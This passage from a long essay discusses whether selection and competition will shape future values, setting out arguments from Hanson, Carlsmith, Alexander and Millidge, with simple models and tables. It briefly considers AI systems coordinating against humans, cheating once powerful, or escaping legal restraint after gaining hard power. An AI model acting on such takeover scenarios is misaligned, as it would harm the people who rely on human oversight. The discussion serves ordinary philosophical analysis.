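Computing the answer also doesn't remove competition. Somebody has to build the AI before a rival builds one with other aims, and the AI then needs enough power to act on what it finds. It also has to keep that power despite any remaining competition, so the proposal depends on the same safeguards as any other plan to keep selection from determining the future. Those safeguards are needed from the day the AI begins to act, but a worldwide freeze isn't needed while the AI computes the answer.

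The hardest part may be checking the result. If the AI said that people would, on reflection, want something that now repels them, they could not confirm this without doing much of the reflection themselves. They could ask for its reasoning, but would have to judge it by their present values and within a human lifetime. They might then support a bad extrapolation because its summary was persuasive, over a good one that was reported honestly.

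## Whether to accept, steer or stop selected change

Someone who expects selection to determine most values in the distant future still has to decide what to do about it. Hanson advises people who want lasting influence to work with selection. Joe Carlsmith thinks the same forecast would give people a reason to seek more control over who comes after them. Other writers hope to let competition continue and still keep some of what they care about.

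### Working with selection

Hanson sets out his advice most carefully in *Neo Social Darwinism*. Suppose you want to promote something, X, long after you die. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. You will have to promote things now that either last until then or lead to other things that last, and that will tend to promote X.
2. Natural selection is our main account of what lasts and what leads to what.
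3. So you should guess where evolution is going, and look for ways to tilt it towards things that will promote X.

A common way to get X promoted later is to help people like you multiply, since they will probably be the people most likely to promote it. Hanson thinks that living very long, making durable objects or signing long contracts has little influence over long periods. Founding a religion or movement might have more, but he counts that as taking part in cultural evolution.

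All this advice concerns means, so it would serve bad ends as well as good ones, and it doesn't imply that the values that win are better than the ones that lose. Hanson grants that it leaves people's ultimate ends open. But he expects evolutionary considerations to shape their plans so thoroughly that evolving well will "seem a lot like an ultimate end", because people are bad at telling vital means from ends.

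A simple model shows how growth could displace the end it was meant to serve. Suppose a lineage devotes a fixed share c of its resources to X in every generation and puts the rest into growth. After n generations it will be (1 − c)^n times as large as if it had put everything into growth, so the amount it then devotes to X is proportional to c(1 − c)^n. This is greatest when c equals 1/(n + 1). Someone who cares about X nine generations from now should want the lineage to devote 10% to it, but the best share falls to 1% for 99 generations and 0.1% for 999. If a lineage devoted only a thousandth of its effort to music for 25,000 years, its members might forget that music was the reason for growing. The lineage could then keep growing and produce nothing that its founders wanted. This is the main risk of Hanson's advice, and his own remark about means and ends makes it more likely.

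The advice also requires people to guess the direction of future evolution. Hanson accepts that if nobody can usefully predict the distant future, people should ignore long-term effects. He offers his book *The Age of Em* as evidence that prediction is possible. The book is a detailed forecast, but nobody can check its accuracy unless the brain emulations it describes come to exist.

People who don't care about the distant future have no reason to follow the advice. Hanson compares them to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and will probably die in a few months. But unlike the addict, who will lose years they would have wanted, someone indifferent to the year 5000 loses nothing they want. Hanson thinks few people care much about what happens after they die, apart from effects on their children and grandchildren.

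### What spreads and what is good

In October 2026 Hanson published a post titled "Prefer Evolved To Folk Morality". He opens by saying that individuals often have good reasons to indulge in delusions, such as superstitions or a belief in their own destiny. The title fits the conditional argument if it is meant as advice to people who want lasting influence. If it is meant as a claim about what is good, it would also need the premise that morals that spread tend to be better than those that don't.

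History gives that premise little support. In 1700, when Hanson thinks selection was still keeping norms adaptive, slavery was legal in much of the world. Someone who preferred evolved morality would have sided with the slaveholders against the few people who objected. Even if free labour later proved more adaptive, as a defender could answer, nobody knew that at the time. It is also the wrong reason to free anyone, since it implies that slavery would have been acceptable if it had remained more adaptive.

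Hanson thinks it makes much less sense to call morals independent of evolution now that we see each culture's morals as products of its cultural evolution. A reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* replied that this confuses a moral theory with how people arrive at it. People also learned physics through cultural evolution, and physics is still independent of it. A bridge built on bad physics falls down whatever the engineers believe, so the spread of a physical theory is often evidence for it. The spread of a moral view is weaker evidence, because a cruel norm may enrich the people who follow it.

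Philosophers often object that nobody can infer what is good from what evolution favours. Hanson answers that the objection counts equally against any specific claim about what is good. He is right that someone can also ask why the greatest happiness of the greatest number is good, but this shows only that adaptation and its rivals face the same objection. People still have to compare each proposal with the moral judgements they are most confident of, and adaptation fits badly with the judgement that slavery is wrong.

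Hanson denies that his approach obviously recommends war, racism or genocide. Attackers risk retaliation and censure, their victims might have made better allies, and a culture can benefit from keeping its principles even when it could gain by betraying them. A reader of *We Need Elites To Value Adaption* went further, arguing that cultures that let the weak die have repeatedly lost to more humane ones, and cited Christianity's victory over Roman paganism and the defeat of Nazi Germany. These are selected cases, and the European conquests in the Americas could be cited against the claim. Hanson concedes that he can't guarantee that an evolutionary analysis will never recommend atrocities. He adds that people may not always obey principles that forbid them, and that cultural evolution may continue after those principles are gone, but neither possibility would make an atrocity less wrong.

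People can want their society's norms to stay adaptive without treating adaptation as good in itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek warned that moving too far from capitalism could bring down civilisation. In *More Fatal Conceits*, Hanson reads him as wanting to avoid collapse mainly because it would cause many deaths and much suffering, and only secondarily because cultural evolution would go wrong. Someone who wants adaptive norms mainly to prevent suffering could reject one that caused more suffering than it prevented.

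### Seeking more control

Carlsmith accepts an extreme form of Hanson's forecast for the sake of argument. In this version, human values will drift even without AI until our descendants create a world that we would find worthless, even after full reflection. Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to exert more control over it. Hanson instead seems to believe both that the ancient Greeks would be horrified by us on reflection and that we should leave our descendants as free as the Greeks left us. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for being horrified by the future on reflection, and asks why that would be good.

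Control in this sense need not make anyone's present opinions permanent, since it can allow changes that people would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith also denies that it has to involve brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. You divert it to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral rules. You haven't tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example works less well for AI systems, because developers train a mind that already exists in part rather than creating a finished one from nothing. It also works less well for a government that re-educates living people.

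Carlsmith still feels some discomfort about steering the values of future people, and thinks Hanson is right to notice it. In the next essay of the series, Carlsmith explains how the reasons for distrusting AI can extend to other humans and to your own future self. One common argument is that if a very powerful agent's values differ even slightly from yours, it will make a world that you find worthless. But other humans' values differ from yours too. Classical and negative utilitarians, for example, agree about most ordinary choices, but given a galaxy, classical utilitarians would fill it with happiness, while negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, might prefer it empty. Your own values may also change after you read a book or fall in love. Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you can trust only your present self with the future. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky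 accepts that conclusion.

Whether the distrust should spread so far depends on how closely values agree about extreme futures. Suppose two people rate a million possible futures, each person's ratings follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.9 throughout. The first person's favourite will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average on their own ratings and about 4.4 on the other person's, so the second person would lose little by letting the first one choose. Small differences in values would be disastrous only if agreement breaks down among the extreme futures that a powerful agent would pick, and Carlsmith thinks the argument needs a much fuller account of when and why that would happen.

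Controlling value change is risky in practice because several groups may try to do it at once. If each believes that the others would waste the future, they have a reason to race for power, and the race is itself a form of selection. Control also depends on the people in charge being able to foresee which changes they would endorse on reflection, and on power not changing their judgement.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay on Hanson thought there might be less need for control, because AI systems won't necessarily unite against humans. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they have different interests and don't see themselves as one group. Another reader replied that this is reassuring only if many of the systems are reliably on our side. Even if no coalition forms, rivalry among the systems could keep changing their values.

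Scott Alexander, a blogger who has written about Hanson's imagined society of brain emulations, gives a more personal reason to resist. He grants that our ancestors would view the present with as much horror as some people feel about that society. He also finds it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to beings selected to be happy working 18 hours a day. But he thinks people value more than food, safety and employment, which *Brave New World* also provides. He says his own values may be provincial and arbitrary, but "they're my provincial arbitrary values", and he would make great sacrifices to defend them.

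This answers the objection that people need a cosmic justification before they may prefer their own values. But anyone can use the defence, including a Roman slaveholder, so it can't settle a conflict between two groups that each sincerely prefer their own values. People need little foresight to recognise that a future lacks what they love, but much more to work out which sacrifices would prevent that future.

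### Competition and slack

In "Meditations on Moloch", Alexander worried that AI systems able to copy themselves would compete so fiercely that they would lose every value that didn't help them reproduce. On this view, slack (freedom from competitive pressure) preserves values. Beren Millidge disputed this in a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*.

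Plankton compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the others. When one species becomes common, others evolve to counter it, which creates openings for more species. Millidge thinks human values also came from competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, so people evolved affection, and anger at those who cheat. Cultures then turned these drives into ideals such as justice and duty. In Millidge's view, values mostly drift when competition is weak, and most random changes to something that works make it worse.

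Competition produces cooperative values only under certain conditions, and Millidge doubts that AI systems will meet all of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | How AI systems might fail to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Coalitions can restrain any one agent | One system becomes stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides benefit from cooperating | Systems with a single fixed aim have little to exchange |
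| A risk of cheating | Many values exist to prevent it | Systems that can read one another's minds no longer need those values |
| Limited computing power | Agents rely on rules such as "do not steal" | Systems calculate in each case whether betrayal would pay |

Cooperation also needs repeated dealings, but these may not keep a powerful party honest. Suppose two traders each get 3 points a round if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a trader who cheats an honest partner gets 5. The first trader stays honest until the second cheats, then cheats in every later round. If the second trader cheats, they gain 2 points at once and lose 2 in every later round, so they do at least as well by staying honest if the chance of another round is always at least 50%. But if the second trader is strong enough to take 3 points a round even after the first stops cooperating, they lose nothing later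 by cheating, so they always do better by cheating.

The talk started an online debate. One participant replied that no natural force systematically produces goodness, and that competition is no better at it than slack. Millidge mostly agreed, and claimed only that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution. Millidge added that cooperation might be common among future minds but need not include humans. Another participant pointed to how humans treat other animals. In *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a further commenter noted that affection ranges from an animal associating certain peers with food to a friend enjoying someone's company and trying to further their interests. Competition could make the first kind widespread but hardly ever produce the second.

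Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, defends slack on different grounds. Tan argues that competitors pursue measurable stand-ins for their goals, and that those who do this most efficiently survive. They do well in the short run but strip out the variation people need to flourish and to adapt to later changes. Tan thinks modern technology has intensified this process, making popular culture, universities and cities more formulaic. The article is a perspective piece and doesn't test this interpretation directly. The simulated market that charged AI agents for every token is a small example of what Tan describes, since selection for brevity reduced both accuracy and variety.

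Both sides may be right about different periods. A commenter on *Moloch and the pareto optimal frontier* suggested that competitiveness and human values can improve together for a long time, because better technology helps with both. Once technology stopped improving, a society could gain more of one only by giving up some of the other. If so, the good that competition has produced so far is weak evidence about a technologically mature future. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith says the hardest version of the problem is the one in which good values have inherent disadvantages in competition.

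Relying on competition therefore takes little planning, but it assumes that someone can tell in advance whether the favourable conditions will last. If they don't, nobody can correct the result.

### Successors worth having

Some people would accept successors who want different things from us, so long as we would value their flourishing. They might be content with descendants who had strange music and no interest in marriage, if those descendants' lives contained joy, curiosity and friendship. The successors need not be biological. Carlsmith points out that people like Yudkowsky generally care about the welfare of AI systems and don't mind that they run on silicon. These people fear that the AI systems we actually get will create nothing of value.

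Hanson is more hopeful, because he expects people to design AI systems for roles that humans now fill, and expects law and social pressure to restrain those systems. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument, because an AI system can do a human job without having human values, and laws that protect humans may stop working once AI systems hold most of the hard power.

The proposal gives up particular loyalties for a broader goal. It also assumes that we can tell whether minds very unlike ours are conscious and flourishing. In *Posthuman Life*, the philosopher David Roden doubts that people can evaluate posthuman lives before any exist, and concludes that we have an interest in creating some to find out. That might justify a small, reversible experiment, but it is a bad reason to give posthumans control of the planet. The successors will also be subject to selection. Unless joy and friendship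 help them spread, or someone protects those traits, choosing good successors only sets the starting point for further change.

### Hanson's remedies for cultural drift

Hanson wants to make his own culture more adaptive before more fertile groups replace it. In *Join we meta adaptionists*, he calls his culture's adaptation his main priority, "as a way to save as much of it as possible". Adaptation now serves his other values, whereas in 2023 he was tempted to treat winning as his core value. He especially wants to save open inquiry. He would ally with people who share his priority even if they disagree with him about much else. He has also become wary of cultural activism.

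One remedy is futarchy, a system of government Hanson invented, in which a society decides what it wants and uses betting markets to help choose how to get it. Suppose the goal is to have a million people living in space by 2200. If traders put the chance of reaching it at 12% with some new school policy and 9% without it, the government adopts the policy. Traders get their money back on bets about the option it rejects. Hanson likes this goal because a collapsing civilisation would not reach it, and because citizens may accept sacrifices for something they hold sacred. But a government could also reach the goal by sacrificing what he wants to save, for instance by banning open inquiry.

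He has also proposed markets in adaptation itself. In *The end of culture*, he suggests rewarding a group's leaders when market estimates of its future adaptive success rise, and firing them when the estimates fall. *Toward adaption futures* explains how to measure that success. Researchers would survey the habits and attitudes of people around the world now and again in a century or two. The success of a culture x is

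a(x) = f(x)/n(x),

where n(x) is its share of people today and f(x) is its share in the later survey. A group's score is the average for its members. Here is an invented example with three cultures:

| Culture | Share today | Share in 150 years | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Moderately religious | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| Strictly religious | 10% | 40% | 4 |

A town with 50%, 40% and 10% of its people in these cultures scores 1.05, and one with 80%, 15% and 5% scores 0.75. Traders could buy assets that pay more when a town's score is higher, so today's prices would be estimates of each town's success.

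Some changes happen without anyone's influence. If rising wealth made people secular, secular groups would score well even if nobody had copied them. Hanson would estimate such trends and correct for them, but he would keep the correction simple and attribute doubtful cases to influence. This could count reflection as influence. If many people separately reasoned their way to opposing some cruelty, his measure might attribute their change of view to the few who had opposed it first.

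Tan's worry about measurable stand-ins applies here too, since leaders could raise scores by teaching people to display the habits the survey counts. Hanson thinks the long wait is manageable because traders can sell to one another, as they do with shares. But companies report profits every year, while these markets might go a century without a result to correct them.

Hanson himself raises the strong objection that firms' cultures still decay, even though share prices already estimate how well firms will do in the long run and chief executives have large incentives to raise them. He replies that preventing this decay would be valuable in its own right and would raise hopes for whole societies. In *Culture-Guiding Futarchy*, he proposes testing the idea on public companies, with markets that link a firm's future share price to measures of its culture and to its choices of policy and leaders.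 This would cost far less than experimenting on a nation and would give results within years.

Another of his posts from October 2026, "Directed Culture Trials", warns that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. Trials in whole communities could test shared norms that no individual can try alone, but they would have to be large and slow. Suppose a norm raises births from 1.9 to 2.0 per woman, and communities' averages otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 66 communities of 1,000 women with the norm and 66 without it, and they would have to wait about 30 years. They would learn only one norm's effect on births in one generation. People would also have to consent to live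 under norms someone else had assigned.

All these remedies need public support. In *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, Hanson concludes that cultural elites will denounce market estimates that conflict with deeply held morals. His example is the Policy Analysis Market, a project for betting on events in the Middle East, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2003 after senators attacked it. He also cites the agreement of five AI language models, which a reader reasonably called poor evidence. He therefore thinks no system of government will be enough unless elites come to value adaptation much more. This lowers his already low estimate of the odds of success, but he still thinks the attempt is worthwhile, partly because the next civilisation might learn from it.

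People might instead change which values are adaptive. If a society paid parents enough that demanding careers no longer reduced family size, people could keep valuing those careers without their numbers shrinking. In a comment on *The value of that innovation will go away*, Hanson agrees that people could coordinate to gain some control over what becomes adaptive, but fears we won't be ready to do so soon. Such a policy would also have to last as long as the values it protected.

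A reader of *Neo Social Darwinism* preferred to maintain diversity because nobody knows which threats are coming. Growing vegetables would matter after a social collapse, while peacemaking would matter more if technology advanced. Maintaining diversity requires less foresight than any plan to choose which cultures should succeed. If 20 independent cultures each had a 10% chance of surviving a catastrophe, the chance that at least one survived would be 88%. But any particular culture, such as the one Hanson wants to save, would still have only a 10% chance.
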